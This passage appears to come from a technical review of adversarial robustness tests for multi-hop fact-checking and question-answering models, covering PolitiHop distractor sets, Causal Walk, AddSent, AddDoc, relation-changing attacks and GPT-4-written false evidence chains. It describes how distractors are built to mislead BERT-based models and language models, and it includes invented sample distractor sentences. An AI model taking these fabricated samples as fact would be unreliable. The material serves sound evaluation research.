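If the swap made ten correct verdicts wrong and no wrong verdicts correct, chance would be a poor explanation for the fall in accuracy. If it made 20 correct verdicts wrong and 10 wrong verdicts correct, the same fall would be fairly weak evidence of a real effect. The fall is significant at p < 0.05 only if five or fewer wrong verdicts became correct, since 16 losses and 6 gains give a p-value of 0.052. Thirty changed verdicts would not be surprising, because the swap replaces up to half of the input.

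Nobody can do this test from the published results, because it needs the model's verdict on each claim in both sets. The notes that Ostrowski and colleagues published with the data list the claims, articles, labels and annotated evidence, but no model predictions. A researcher would have to rebuild the entity-overlap set and retrain the model. Drawing several sets of distractors for the same claims would then take little work, and would show how much the result depends on the particular sentences drawn.

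A larger test set would also help. On WNLI, a language-understanding test with 147 examples, the best existing model already got 94.5% right. Card and colleagues estimated that a new model would have to beat it by 5.26 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. PolitiHop's test set isn't much bigger, and a less accurate model has more room to change its answers in both directions. If accuracy had stayed at 82.0%, that would also have been weak evidence of robustness, because the test could easily miss a real fall of a few points.

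### Results for low and high overlap

Ostrowski and colleagues also split the development part of the entity-overlap set into examples with overlap below 40% and the rest, and report separate scores for each group. They include BERT's scores here, though not in the main comparison.

| | Transformer-XH, overlap under 40% | Transformer-XH, 40% or more | BERT, under 40% | BERT, 40% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
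| Accuracy | 77.0 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 66.7 |
| Macro-F1 | 62.5 | 63.6 | 62.0 | 47.5 |
| Evidence F1 | 59.1 | 48.5 | 57.7 | 46.2 |
| Evidence precision | 46.2 | 35.5 | 45.1 | 33.8 |
| FEVER score | 62.3 | 60.9 | 59.0 | 49.3 |

BERT's macro-F1 is 14.5 points lower in the high-overlap group, while Transformer-XH's is slightly higher. The contrast in FEVER scores is similar. This is the main evidence that Transformer-XH handles shared names better than BERT does.

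The two models differ much less in how their other scores change with overlap. Evidence precision is about 11 points lower in the high-overlap group for both models, and accuracy is 6.0 points lower for Transformer-XH and 8.7 points lower for BERT. If overlap makes evidence harder to find, it does so almost equally for the two models. Transformer-XH's macro-F1 can rise while its accuracy falls because macro-F1 weights the three verdicts equally.

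The counts below are a reconstruction. They assume the group sizes of 61 and 69 examples that fit the published percentages.

| | Low overlap (61 examples) | High overlap (69 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XH: correct verdicts | 47 | 49 |
| BERT: correct verdicts | 46 | 46 |
| Transformer-XH: verdict and full evidence set | 38 | 42 |
| BERT: verdict and full evidence set | 36 | 34 |

In the high-overlap group, Transformer-XH gets three more verdicts right than BERT and leads by eight examples on the FEVER score. BERT's drop between the groups could also be due to chance. An unpaired test, used because the groups contain different examples, gives p-values of about 0.27 for accuracy and 0.26 for the FEVER score. These p-values are probably too low, because several development examples can come from one claim, with different evidence sets but the same verdict. So 130 examples carry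 less information than 130 separate claims would.

The researchers sorted the examples by overlap rather than assigning it at random, so the groups may differ in other ways. A likely difference is the size of the evidence set, which has a large effect on the scores in the same data. For Transformer-XH, evidence precision is 29.2% when the set has one or two sentences and 56.2% when it has three or more, because the model selects six sentences in either case. The FEVER score falls from 74.4 for the smaller sets to 42.4 for the larger ones, because a small set is easier to find in full.

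If the high-overlap group contains more small evidence sets, precision would be lower there even if shared names did no harm. The FEVER score would be higher, which could hide some harm. If the group contains fewer small sets, both effects reverse. Comparing examples with evidence sets of equal size would remove this problem. Better still, researchers could give each claim two sets of distractors, one with high overlap and one with low, and compare the model's answers.

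This breakdown also doesn't match the main results. Here, Transformer-XH meets the FEVER score's criterion for success on 38 + 42 = 80 examples, but its FEVER score of 46.8 in the main comparison, on the same development set, corresponds to only 66 of 141. Leaving out some examples can't explain a higher number of successes, so the breakdown must come from a different model or a different run.

The breakdown by evidence-set size may come from a model trained on the entity-overlap set. In the earlier version of the paper, Ostrowski and colleagues report that such a model had a FEVER score of 61.7 on the development set, much closer to the scores in the breakdown. The match isn't exact, though, because that model's evidence precision was 45.4% and the breakdown implies an average of about 40.5%. If the model in the breakdown did train on entity-overlap distractors, its stable FEVER score may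 show only that a model can learn to handle them, not that one trained on ordinary articles already does.

### Attention between sentences

Ostrowski and colleagues also examined how much each sentence contributes to the others in Transformer-XH's last extra layer. They divided each attention weight by the average weight for the same input, so a ratio of 1 means average attention.

| Information flows from | To evidence sentences | To non-evidence sentences |
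|---|---|---|
| Evidence sentences | 1.076 | 1.085 |
| Non-evidence sentences | 0.964 | 0.966 |

Evidence sentences contribute about 8% more than average and non-evidence sentences about 3% less. The difference is highly significant (p < 10⁻³⁰), but that is because there are so many weights to average, 400 for an input of 20 sentences. The researchers describe the effect as quite limited and regard it as a weakness of Transformer-XH on this task.

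The layer gives evidence sentences only slightly more weight than other sentences. If three of ten sentences are evidence and the layer weights all ten equally, 30% of the information each sentence receives comes from evidence. With ratios of 1.08 for evidence and 0.965 for non-evidence, that share rises to about 32%, and the other 68% still comes from non-evidence sentences. A distractor can therefore affect the vectors of the evidence sentences even if the model later gives the distractor a low importance weight. This is another way the swap could lower accuracy without harming evidence selection.

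The ratios also show that evidence sentences contribute slightly more to non-evidence sentences than to each other. If the layer linked pieces of evidence to one another, information from evidence should flow mainly to other evidence. But an average over many inputs could hide strong links in a few of them, and the links might form in the first two layers, which the researchers don't report.

Attention weights are an uncertain guide to how a model reaches its answer. Atanasova cites studies which found that the weights don't always reflect the reasons for a prediction, and that very different weights can often produce the same prediction. When she summarises the PolitiHop result in her thesis, she mentions that evidence sentences receive higher weights but not how small the difference is. A more direct check would be to block the flow of information between sentences in the trained model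 and count how many verdicts change.

### How the paper summarises the effect of shared names

The conference paper describes the effect in four places, and the descriptions don't agree.

| Part of the paper | Effect on Transformer-XH | Effect on BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | no negative effect on evidence selection or verdicts ("the models" in general) | the same |
| Results | robust to overlap | not tested |
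| Analysis | more confusion in selecting evidence, no significant effect on verdicts | a larger negative effect on both |
| Conclusion | slightly better than BERT in most settings | "easily fooled", especially when selecting evidence |

The introduction matches the main test-set comparison on evidence selection, which improved there. It doesn't match the breakdown by overlap, in which both models select evidence less precisely when overlap is high. The analysis describes the breakdown more accurately, but the paper reports no significance test for the breakdown, and Transformer-XH's accuracy is six points lower in the high-overlap group. Ostrowski and colleagues were more emphatic about BERT in the earlier version of the paper, where they called the effect on it "big". They changed this to "bigger" for the conference.

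The gap in evidence precision between the two overlap groups is similar for both models, at 11.3 points for BERT and 10.7 for Transformer-XH, although the paper concludes that BERT is particularly weak at selecting evidence. The models differ much more in macro-F1, which measures verdicts.

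## The same claims with misleading or balanced evidence

A random sentence that shares a name with the evidence is usually about another subject, so a model can reject it without following the argument. Zhang and colleagues built two harder test sets from the same PolitiHop claims. In Hard PolitiHop, the distractors are about a subject close to the claim's and support the opposite verdict on a similar claim. Symmetric PolitiHop adds a counterpart to each claim, so true and false claims are equally common. The results suggest that a model's scores on PolitiHop can be stable mainly because most of the claims are false.

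### Hard and Symmetric PolitiHop

GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, wrote the new material. The procedure for one claim is:

1. GPT-4 writes a modified claim that is similar to the original and runs parallel to it.
2. GPT-4 writes evidence that gives the modified claim the opposite verdict. If the original claim is false, the new evidence supports the modified one.
3. The new evidence must neither support nor refute the original claim.
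4. For Hard PolitiHop, the new evidence replaces the non-evidence sentences, and the model judges the original claim.
5. For Symmetric PolitiHop, the modified claim and its evidence become an extra example next to the original. This set leaves out half-true claims.

One PolitiHop claim is that Shands Hospital in Gainesville, Florida, has confirmed its first case of coronavirus. Zhang and colleagues show that refuting it takes two sentences from the PolitiFact article. One identifies Shands as part of the University of Florida Health network, and the other quotes a member of that network's communications team saying it had no cases. The table shows an invented addition of each kind for this claim; Lakeview Hospital is fictitious.

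| | Entity-overlap set | Hard PolitiHop | Symmetric PolitiHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented addition | "The University of Florida raised its tuition fees in the autumn." | "Lakeview Hospital in Orlando said on Monday that a patient had tested positive for the coronavirus." | The claim "Lakeview Hospital in Orlando has confirmed its first case of coronavirus", with the Hard PolitiHop sentence as evidence |
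| Claims to judge | Shands | Shands | Shands and Lakeview |
| Right verdict | false | false | false for Shands, true for Lakeview |
| Always answering "false" | right | right | right for Shands, wrong for Lakeview |

A model can reject the sentence about tuition fees by topic alone. The Lakeview sentence describes a coronavirus case in a Florida hospital, so the model has to distinguish that hospital from the correct one.

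Hard PolitiHop still changes more than one thing because, like the entity-overlap set, it also removes whatever the original non-evidence sentences contributed to the verdict. Zhang and colleagues don't describe any human check of GPT-4's sentences or explain what counts as the opposite verdict for a half-true claim.

Symmetric PolitiHop also has a shared-evidence version, in which both claims in a pair come with the same merged set of sentences. A model that used only this evidence would give both claims the same verdict and get exactly half of them right.

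### Accuracy on the three versions

Zhang and colleagues compared nine models, all of which use BERT to encode the text.

| Model | How it reaches a verdict | Original | Entity-overlap set | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Concat | reads the claim and all sentences as one text | 76.0 | 74.5 | 71.5 |
| GEAR | passes information between sentences in a graph | 75.5 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| KGAT | does the same with finer-grained attention | 77.0 | 74.5 | 74.0 |
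| Transformer-XH | adds hop layers to BERT | 75.5 | 77.0 | 72.34 |
| CICR | corrects for bias with two methods from causal inference | 76.0 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| CLEVER | subtracts the output of a model that sees only the claim | 76.0 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| CICR-graph | CICR with Causal Walk's graph network | 78.0 | 77.5 | 76.5 |
| CLEVER-graph | CLEVER with Causal Walk's graph network | 78.0 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
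| Causal Walk | follows paths from sentence to sentence | 80.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |

Transformer-XH's accuracy of 72.34% on Hard PolitiHop can't be right for a test set of 200 claims, because every accuracy on that set is a multiple of 0.5 percentage points. It matches 102 correct answers out of 141, the size of PolitiHop's development set, so the table may include a development score by mistake.

For the other eight models, average accuracy is 1.1 points lower on the entity-overlap set than on the original articles (about two claims out of 200) and 2.3 points lower on Hard PolitiHop (about five claims). All eight do worse on Hard PolitiHop than on the original articles, which suggests that the effect is real, though small for each model.

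These drops are not directly comparable with those in the 2021 experiment, which compared the entity-overlap set with the even split. Zhang and colleagues mention an average of 24 non-evidence sentences per claim, so they appear to start from full articles. Moving from a full article to the entity-overlap set therefore removes many sentences and changes the rest, and the shorter input could offset any harm from shared names.

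Zhang and colleagues take Causal Walk's steady scores on PolitiHop as proof that it is robust to misleading evidence. But something about PolitiHop probably helps keep the scores level, because the same nine designs are much less stable on FEVER. When trained on FEVER claims, they score between 78.7% and 90.2% on FEVER but only between 57.8% and 62.1% on an adversarial version of it.

### How label frequency can look like robustness

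A program that always answers "false" gets 149 or 150 of the 200 test claims right, depending on which of Ostrowski and colleagues' figures is correct. KGAT gets 154 right on the original articles and 149 on the entity-overlap set. This drop is only 2.5 points, but it erases KGAT's lead over the program. BERT-Concat and CICR also lose their leads, with drops of 1.5 points each.

A model that can no longer interpret the evidence can default to the most common verdict. Suppose a model uses the evidence to recognise 15 half-true or true claims but mislabels 5 false ones. It gets 159 of the 200 claims right (149 − 5 + 15), or 79.5%. If new distractors made the evidence useless to the model and it answered "false" every time, it would still get 149 right, or 74.5%. A five-point drop can therefore mean that the model has completely lost the ability the test is supposed to measure.

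When most claims share a label, a model can also lose a shortcut without losing accuracy. For example, the Facebook notice goes with "false" in the training data, where its 85 copies may come from only about 35 articles because an article appears once for each of its evidence sets. If a test removes the notice, a model that has learned this link may still answer "false" because most claims are false. Its accuracy would then stay the same even though it never used the evidence.

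Defaulting to "false" can't explain every result. On Hard PolitiHop, BERT-Concat, GEAR, KGAT and CLEVER score below 74.5%, so they must have labelled some false claims as half-true or true. Such errors are to be expected from distractors that support a similar claim. Causal Walk gets 158 claims right on both altered sets, still eight or nine more than the program.

Results on the symmetric set are easier to interpret because a model that always answers "false" gets only half of it right. Zhang and colleagues tested four models on this set and on the true and false claims from the entity-overlap set.

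| | Always "false" (calculated) | GEAR | CICR-graph | CLEVER-graph | Causal Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-overlap set, true and false claims only | 87.7 | 89.47 | 87.72 | 86.55 | 88.30 |
| Symmetric | 50.0 | 51.17 | 51.75 | 52.05 | 57.02 |
| Symmetric, shared evidence | 50.0 | 50.88 | 50.58 | 53.22 | 54.09 |

The percentages are consistent with 171 claims in the first row and 342 in the other two. If 150 of the 171 claims are false, a program that always answers "false" scores 87.7%, the same as CICR-graph. (The published label counts give 149 out of 170, or 87.6%.) GEAR gets three more claims right than this program, Causal Walk gets one more and CLEVER-graph gets two fewer. High scores on these claims therefore don't show that the models use the evidence at all.

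GEAR got 153 answers right in the first row, more than the 150 it got right on all 200 claims, so the figures must come from models that chose between two verdicts instead of three.

As a rough estimate, suppose each model gets as many original claims right in the symmetric set as in the entity-overlap set. GEAR would then get 175 − 153 = 22 of the 171 counterparts right, and Causal Walk would get 195 − 151 = 44. Always answering "false" would get 21 right. Causal Walk does better than the others, but it would still get roughly three in four counterparts wrong.

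With 342 examples, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Causal Walk's 57.02% is more than two standard errors above 50%, while the other three models' scores are within one. With shared evidence, Causal Walk's lead over chance falls to 4.1 points, or about one and a half standard errors, so it is uncertain whether even Causal Walk does better than chance.

Models that use the evidence could still score near 50%, because they were trained on articles in which false claims far outnumber true ones. A model might correctly rate the claim about Lakeview as more likely to be true than the claim about Shands, and still answer "false" to both. Counting the pairs in which the model rates the true claim as more likely would reveal this, but Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy.

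Balancing the labels also doesn't remove every shortcut. Most of the original claims are false, so most of the counterparts that GPT-4 wrote are true. A model trained on such pairs could learn to recognise GPT-4's style and score 87.7% again by answering "true" when it appears and "false" otherwise. The models in the table can't have learned this, because they trained on the original PolitiHop articles.

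*EX-FEVER* (2023), a dataset of more than 60,000 multi-hop claims about Wikipedia articles, was balanced from the start. Annotators first wrote a claim that the articles support, then altered it to produce one that the articles refute and one that they neither support nor refute. Each verdict applies to about a third of the claims, so a model that always gives the same verdict gets only about a third right. Annotators were also told to avoid adding words like "not" where possible, since models tend to learn that negation means "refuted".

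### How Causal Walk works

Causal Walk is designed to base its verdict on a path through the evidence instead of on cues such as the Facebook notice. Zhang and colleagues describe the task with four variables. *G* is the input (the claim and the sentences), and *L* is the verdict. *R* is the reasoning path, a sequence of sentences that starts from the claim. *U* stands for hidden biases, such as annotators' habits, that affect both the input and the verdict.

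An ordinary model learns P(*L* | *G*), the probability of a verdict given the input, which includes any correlation that *U* creates between them. Zhang and colleagues instead want P(*L* | do(*G*)), the probability of a verdict if someone set the input directly, so that *U* had no influence on it. Since nobody can observe *U*, they use front-door adjustment, a formula from research on causal inference. It relies on a mediator, which is a variable through which a cause has its effect. Here the mediator is the path:

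P(*L* | do(*G*)) = Σᵣ P(*r* | *G*) × Σₓ P(*L* | *r*, *x*) × P(*x*)

The first sum covers the possible paths *r*, and the second covers all possible inputs *x*, not just the current one. Suppose 30% of inputs contain the Facebook notice and, for a certain path that doesn't pass through the notice, the probability of "false" is 0.9 if the notice is in the input and 0.4 if it isn't. An ordinary model would give "false" a probability of 0.9 whenever the input contained the notice. The second sum gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55, whether or not the current input contains the notice.

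Causal Walk estimates the two parts of the formula as follows:

1. BERT encodes the claim by itself and each sentence together with the claim. A graph network then passes information between the resulting vectors.
2. A random walk starts at the claim. At each step, a small network scores every possible next sentence, using the vectors for the current sentence, the candidate and the claim. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
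3. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the walk moves from the claim to the sentence about Shands's network with probability 0.5, and from there to the denial with probability 0.6, these two steps together have a probability of 0.3.
4. The model keeps the three most probable paths, with a path length of five.
5. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, turns each path into a single vector. The model combines this vector with an estimate of the average input to predict a verdict.

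Averaging over every possible input isn't feasible, so Causal Walk stores five typical input summaries from the training data for each verdict. The formula uses the same weights P(*x*) for every path, but Causal Walk gives more weight to summaries that match the current path and the verdict it suggests.

### Whether the path is free of hidden biases

Front-door adjustment is valid only under strict conditions, which *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) sets out. The mediator must carry the whole effect of the cause, and no hidden common cause may link the cause to the mediator. Controlling for the cause must remove any such link between the mediator and the outcome. According to *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025), researchers have seldom used the method, mainly because they worry that its assumptions are too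 restrictive.

Zhang and colleagues assume that hidden biases do not affect the path, and that the input affects the verdict only through the path. They don't test either assumption, and the model's design gives reasons to doubt both.

Causal Walk uses its errors on the verdicts to learn which paths to follow. Because the Facebook notice is associated with the verdict "false" in the training data, a walk that passes through the notice will often lead to the right answer. Nothing in the training prevents the model from learning such a walk. If it did, the notice would be part of the path, and averaging over other inputs would not remove its influence.

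The notice can also affect the verdict when it isn't on the path, because the graph network mixes information from all the sentences before the walk begins, and the recurrent network starts from a summary of the whole input.

It is also unclear what *L* refers to. If it is the correct verdict, the model's path can't cause it, because people decided on the verdict before the model processed the article. If it is the model's answer, biases in the training data affect it through what the model has learned, which also determines the path. On either reading, it is hard to defend the assumption that biases don't affect the path.

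Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Prompting*, describe a related method for language models that uses the model's written reasoning as the mediator. They acknowledge that, to simplify the problem, they leave out any link between hidden biases and the reasoning. With LLaMA 3, their method scored 95.4% on ordinary fact-checking claims and 82.3% on adversarial ones, while taking a vote among several written answers scored 93.4% and 79.1%. Their method improved both scores but narrowed the gap between them by only 1.2 points.

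Two variants of Causal Walk provide indirect evidence about the path.

| | Original | Entity-overlap set | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Walk | 80.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Without the averaging over inputs | 77.0 | 78.0 | 77.0 |
| With extra training on evidence labels | 78.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 |

Without the averaging, accuracy is one to three points lower but just as stable across the three sets. The causal adjustment may make the model somewhat more accurate, but it can't be the reason for the stable scores.

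The third row comes from a model whose walk also learned from the annotated evidence sentences. Accuracy on the entity-overlap set was 77%, down from 79% without this training, although the training should help if good paths run through the evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it restricts the walk to a few transitions, so that one wrong step leads to others, whereas their method needs a variety of paths. The drop may also come from the annotations, since PolitiHop's annotators often disagreed about which sentences were evidence. It could also be chance, because two points is only four claims.

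The result is at least a reason not to assume that the model's paths match human reasoning. Researchers could check this more directly by counting how often the most probable paths pass through annotated evidence and how often through the Facebook notice. They could also insert the notice into articles that lack it and see whether the paths change.

### Later use of the test sets

A search of papers up to December 2026 found no later model, language models included, with published results on the entity-overlap set, Hard PolitiHop or Symmetric PolitiHop. The search was short, so it may have missed some. Newer work on similar problems uses other data:

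| Work | What it tested | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Cao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Hop Fact Verification with Structured Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models* | a graph network that uses names and relations extracted by a language model | FEVER and HOVER |
| *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) | 15 language models | 12,306 PolitiFact claims, or 6,153 for models with reasoning or web search |
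| *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) | 16 language models | HOVER and FEVEROUS, another fact-checking dataset |

The entity-overlap set would be an especially relevant test for the model built by Cao and colleagues, who cite the finding about shortcuts in PolitiHop as a reason for their design. The model represents each name as a point in a graph and connects it to every sentence that mentions it. Even a distractor about tuition fees would therefore have a direct link to the evidence about Shands if it mentioned the University of Florida.

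For current language models, Symmetric PolitiHop would be more informative than the entity-overlap set. A model may have memorized PolitiFact's verdict on an original claim, but no fact check exists for a counterpart that GPT-4 made up. If a model did much better on the originals than on the counterparts, it might be relying on memory. Someone would first have to check the counterparts, because a model could also reject GPT-4's invented evidence for conflicting with what it learned about the real world.

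## Distractors that form a competing chain

The sentence about Lakeview Hospital in Hard PolitiHop is harder to reject than one about tuition fees because it points towards a wrong verdict. Researchers who test question-answering models have taken this idea further, first by building distractors that supply a rival answer. Later they built competing chains, which are sets of distractors that link up as real evidence does but lead to a wrong answer. A model that follows shared names without checking how they are related can follow a competing chain as easily as the real one, so these chains test the use of shared names more directly than the entity-overlap set does.

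### From a shared name to a rival answer

One HotpotQA question asks where the company that employed Sachin Warrier as a software engineer has its headquarters. According to one Wikipedia article, Warrier used to be a software engineer at Tata Consultancy Services, and according to another, the company's headquarters are in Mumbai. The company is the linking name because it connects the two pieces of evidence, and a question that depends on such a name is a bridge question.

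If only one text in the input mentions a headquarters, a model can answer "Mumbai" without reading about Warrier. The table shows what different kinds of distractor would add to this question. The AddDoc text is shortened from a real one, and the others are invented.

| Kind of distractor | Added text | Rival answer | Why the rival answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-overlap | "Tata Consultancy Services raised its dividend in the spring." | none | – |
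| AddSent | "The company that Arjun Nair worked for as a hardware engineer has its headquarters in Chicago." | Chicago | different person and job |
| AddDoc | "Valencia Street Circuit Limited is an Indian IT company with headquarters in Delhi." | Delhi | Warrier didn't work there |
| Changed relation | "The company that Sachin Warrier applied to as a software tester has its headquarters in Pune." | Pune | he applied there but didn't work there |
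| Competing chain | "Sachin Warrier worked as a sound engineer at Blue Lotus Audio." "Blue Lotus Audio has its headquarters in Chennai." | Chennai | different job |

With the sentence about the dividend, a model can still use the shortcut, because Mumbai is the only headquarters in the input. The AddDoc text prevents this by adding a second headquarters, Delhi, but a model can reject Delhi if it notices that nothing connects Valencia Street Circuit to Warrier. The competing chain does include a connection to Warrier. Mavi and colleagues define a reasoning chain as a series of conclusions, each a necessary premise for the next. The two sentences about Blue Lotus Audio have this form, and only the word "sound" shows that they answer a different question.

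Distractors that suggest a rival answer go back to Jia and Liang (2017), who tested models on questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Their method, AddSent, changes the names, numbers, nouns and adjectives in a question, picks a fake answer of the right type and combines the two into a statement. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and AddSent adds to the paragraph whichever version makes the model do worst. The average F1 score of sixteen models, which gives partial credit for words shared with the right answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With a randomly chosen version, the published scores average 46.6, so most of the fall does not depend on choosing the worst one. People lost only 3.4 points with a random version. Jia and Liang use the term "overstability" for the models' failure to distinguish a sentence that answers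 the question from one that only shares words with it.

### Copying the document that contains the answer

HotpotQA gives a model ten documents per question. Two contain the evidence, and eight are Wikipedia articles whose wording resembles the question. For the question about Warrier, none of these eight mentions a headquarters, so a model can find the answer by looking for one. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 randomly sampled bridge questions.

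Their method, AddDoc, closes the shortcut in four steps:

1. Copy the document that contains the answer and replace the answer with a similar word, such as "Delhi" for "Mumbai". If the program finds no suitable word, it uses a random answer from another question.
2. Replace the linking name in the copy. Otherwise the copy would place the headquarters of Tata Consultancy Services in Delhi, which would be a second valid answer. The program normally takes the document's title as the linking name and replaces it with a random title, such as "Valencia Street Circuit". It also replaces the title of the other evidence document wherever that appears in the copy.
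3. Add another document that mentions the new title. Without this step, a model could learn to ignore any document whose title appears nowhere else in the input.
4. Remove an original distractor for each document added, so that the total stays at ten.

Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered examples and found none in which the fake answer contradicted the real one. They then tested a one-hop model, which compares the question with the documents once, and a two-hop model, which compares them twice and can focus on different words of the question each time. The two-hop model also learned to find the linking name before the answer. A second version of each model also learned from labels marking the evidence sentences. The main test used four altered copies of each document that contains the answer. The table gives exact-match scores.

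| Model | Ordinary training, original documents | Ordinary training, AddDoc | Training with AddDoc, original documents | Training with AddDoc, AddDoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| One-hop with evidence labels | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-hop | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop with evidence labels | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

With ordinary training, the one-hop model lost 37% of its correct answers. A rough calculation shows that word matching alone could cause a loss of about this size. Bridge questions make up about 79% of the set, and about 52% of those sampled had a shortcut. A model that chose at random among the real answer and four fakes would keep one in five of its correct answers to such questions. If its correct answers were spread evenly over all questions, it would lose 0.79 × 0.52 × 0.8 = 33% of them. The errors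 also fit this explanation, since in 96.3% of the cases where AddDoc turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the one-hop model's new answer included text from an altered document.

The two-hop model lost 27% of its correct answers. Its design and its training on linking names helped, but it still relied on shortcuts for many questions. Transformer-XH could also rely on shortcuts, despite its extra layers.

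Training on AddDoc examples closed much of the gap, and evidence labels closed most of the rest. With both, each model lost less than half a point.

The one-hop model may have recovered because it learned to use both pieces of evidence, or because it learned to recognise the altered documents. Jiang and Bansal found that models trained without step 3 did equally well on a test that included it, so they hadn't simply learned to ignore unfamiliar titles. But AddDoc leaves other oddities. The altered document about Warrier's company describes a street circuit as an information technology business and places Delhi in the state of Maharashtra.

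AddDoc can't fix every question. One question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's first film as a director. A single document names both the director and the producers, so no distractor can make a second document necessary without contradicting that document.

### Changing relations and keeping names

AddDoc's altered documents are easy to separate from the evidence because they have new names. In *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2021), Ding, Wang and colleagues argue that a distractor with new names may seem irrelevant to the question and so mislead a model less. They therefore kept the names and changed the relations between them.

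One method first builds a graph of the names and relations in the relevant paragraphs and finds the shortest path from a name in the question to the answer. A version of BERT then estimates which words in the question belong to which hop. The method changes the nouns, verbs and adjectives of one hop, adds a fake answer, turns the result into a statement and inserts it into every paragraph.

The right answer to a question about an island northwest of the capital of Hawaii is Laysan. The program generated a sentence placing "the island of Guangzhou" "adjacent 808 l/s southwest" of the capital. The distance in the original question is in nautical miles, but "l/s" usually stands for litres per second. Ding and colleagues do not report checking how people handle such sentences.

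They tested the standard HotpotQA baseline and two models that use graphs, DFGN and SAE.

| Model | Exact match, original | Exact match, with distractor | Evidence F1, original | Evidence F1, with distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.5 | 29.9 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| DFGN | 55.9 | 25.6 | 82.1 | 27.4 |
| SAE | 67.7 | 43.0 | 87.4 | 54.1 |

Evidence selection got much worse for all three models with these distractors, whereas Transformer-XH's had improved on the entity-overlap set. Part of the difference comes from the procedure, which puts the same false sentence in every paragraph, so a model can select it several times. But the distractor also gives a complete answer to a question very similar to the real one. Among the wrong predictions that Ding and colleagues examined, 51.1% gave the fake answer and 89.2% included the false sentence as evidence.

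DFGN lost more than half of its correct answers and scored below the simpler baseline, although it was designed to follow links from name to name. The loss was largest on questions with successive hops, where exact match fell from 54.8% to 16.4%. On yes-or-no comparisons, it fell only from 82.6% to 74.4%.

Ding and colleagues also tested distractors in which the program changed the question's names but not the relations, which helps show how much of this harm depends on keeping the names.

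| Model | Exact match with changed relations | Exact match with changed names |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 29.9 | 30.9 |
| DFGN | 25.6 | 26.2 |

They take the lower scores with changed relations as support for their argument about names. But the differences are at most one point, compared with total losses of 13 and 30 points. For these two models, a sentence that answers a similar question causes nearly all of the loss, whether or not it has the same names. The overlap in wording has a larger effect. DFGN's exact match was 28.5% when the program changed both hops of questions with successive hops, compared with 16.4% when it changed only the first.

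Training on the distractors helped here too. Ding and colleagues added altered examples equal to a quarter of the training set, which raised DFGN's exact match on the altered questions from 25.6% to 39.8% and lowered it on ordinary ones by 1.9 points. When they trained the baseline only on altered examples, it scored 49.0% on altered questions and 41.0% on ordinary ones. A distractor that only gets in the way can't make a question easier, so the baseline must have learned to use something about the altered input. It may have used the repetition, because a sentence that appears in every paragraph is easy to identify as false. Such a sentence also resembles the question, so it could help the model work out what type of answer to give. A high score after training on distractors is therefore weak evidence that a model combines facts.

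### Generating a complete false chain

By 2024, researchers most wanted to test large language models, which answer questions without special training on HotpotQA. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) tested three of them on 2,000 AddDoc examples and found that their scores did not fall. Llama-2-13B's F1 rose from 50.3 to 51.7, Llama-2-70B's rose from 53.9 to 54.6, and Mixtral's stayed at 58.0.

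These scores could mean that the models found the connection between Warrier and his employer. They could also mean that the models rejected a street circuit as an implausible IT company, or remembered from training where Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters. Bhuiya and colleagues wanted distractors that were harder to reject, so they had GPT-4 write complete false chains:

1. Start from a HotpotQA question and its two sub-questions. These come from an existing sample of 1,000 questions whose sub-questions people had checked. For the running example, the first sub-question would ask which company Warrier worked for as a software engineer, and the second where that company has its headquarters.
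2. Find a detail that a program can change without making the question meaningless, such as "software" in "software engineer".
3. Replace the detail. GPT-4 supplies a new name if the detail is a name. Otherwise a smaller language model suggests words, and the program keeps those that fit the sentence but differ enough from the original.
4. Give the altered sub-questions to GPT-4, which invents an answer to the first and writes a paragraph about it. It then uses the invented answer in the second sub-question and writes another paragraph.
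5. Replace two of the eight original distractors with these paragraphs, or four of them for a stronger test.

In one of their examples, the question is how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The program changed "home" to "playoff". GPT-4 then wrote one paragraph that places the playoff games in the Maple Leaf Arena and another that gives this arena 4,500 seats. To avoid answering 4,500, a reader has to notice that the question is about home games.

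#### Can people still answer the questions?

A false chain is a fair test only if the original answer is still the only right one. Bhuiya and colleagues inspected 232 examples and discarded 13 in which a generated paragraph contradicted the evidence. All 13 were among the 132 examples with a changed ordinary word; the other 100 were a sample of those with a changed name.

Bhuiya and colleagues also gave 49 questions to five people. For each question, the participants saw the relevant lines from the real and false paragraphs and chose from four or five answers. On average, they got 70.6% right. A score based on agreement among the five was 84.6%, and at least one person was right on 95.9% of the questions. The researchers conclude that the distractors aren't a problem for people.

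The results don't fully support that conclusion. The participants had an easier task than the models, since they read only the relevant lines and could choose from a list, but they still got nearly three in ten answers wrong. Some of the errors may come from hard questions or lapses of attention, but the study can't show how many because it had no version without the false lines.

#### What the false chains did to language models

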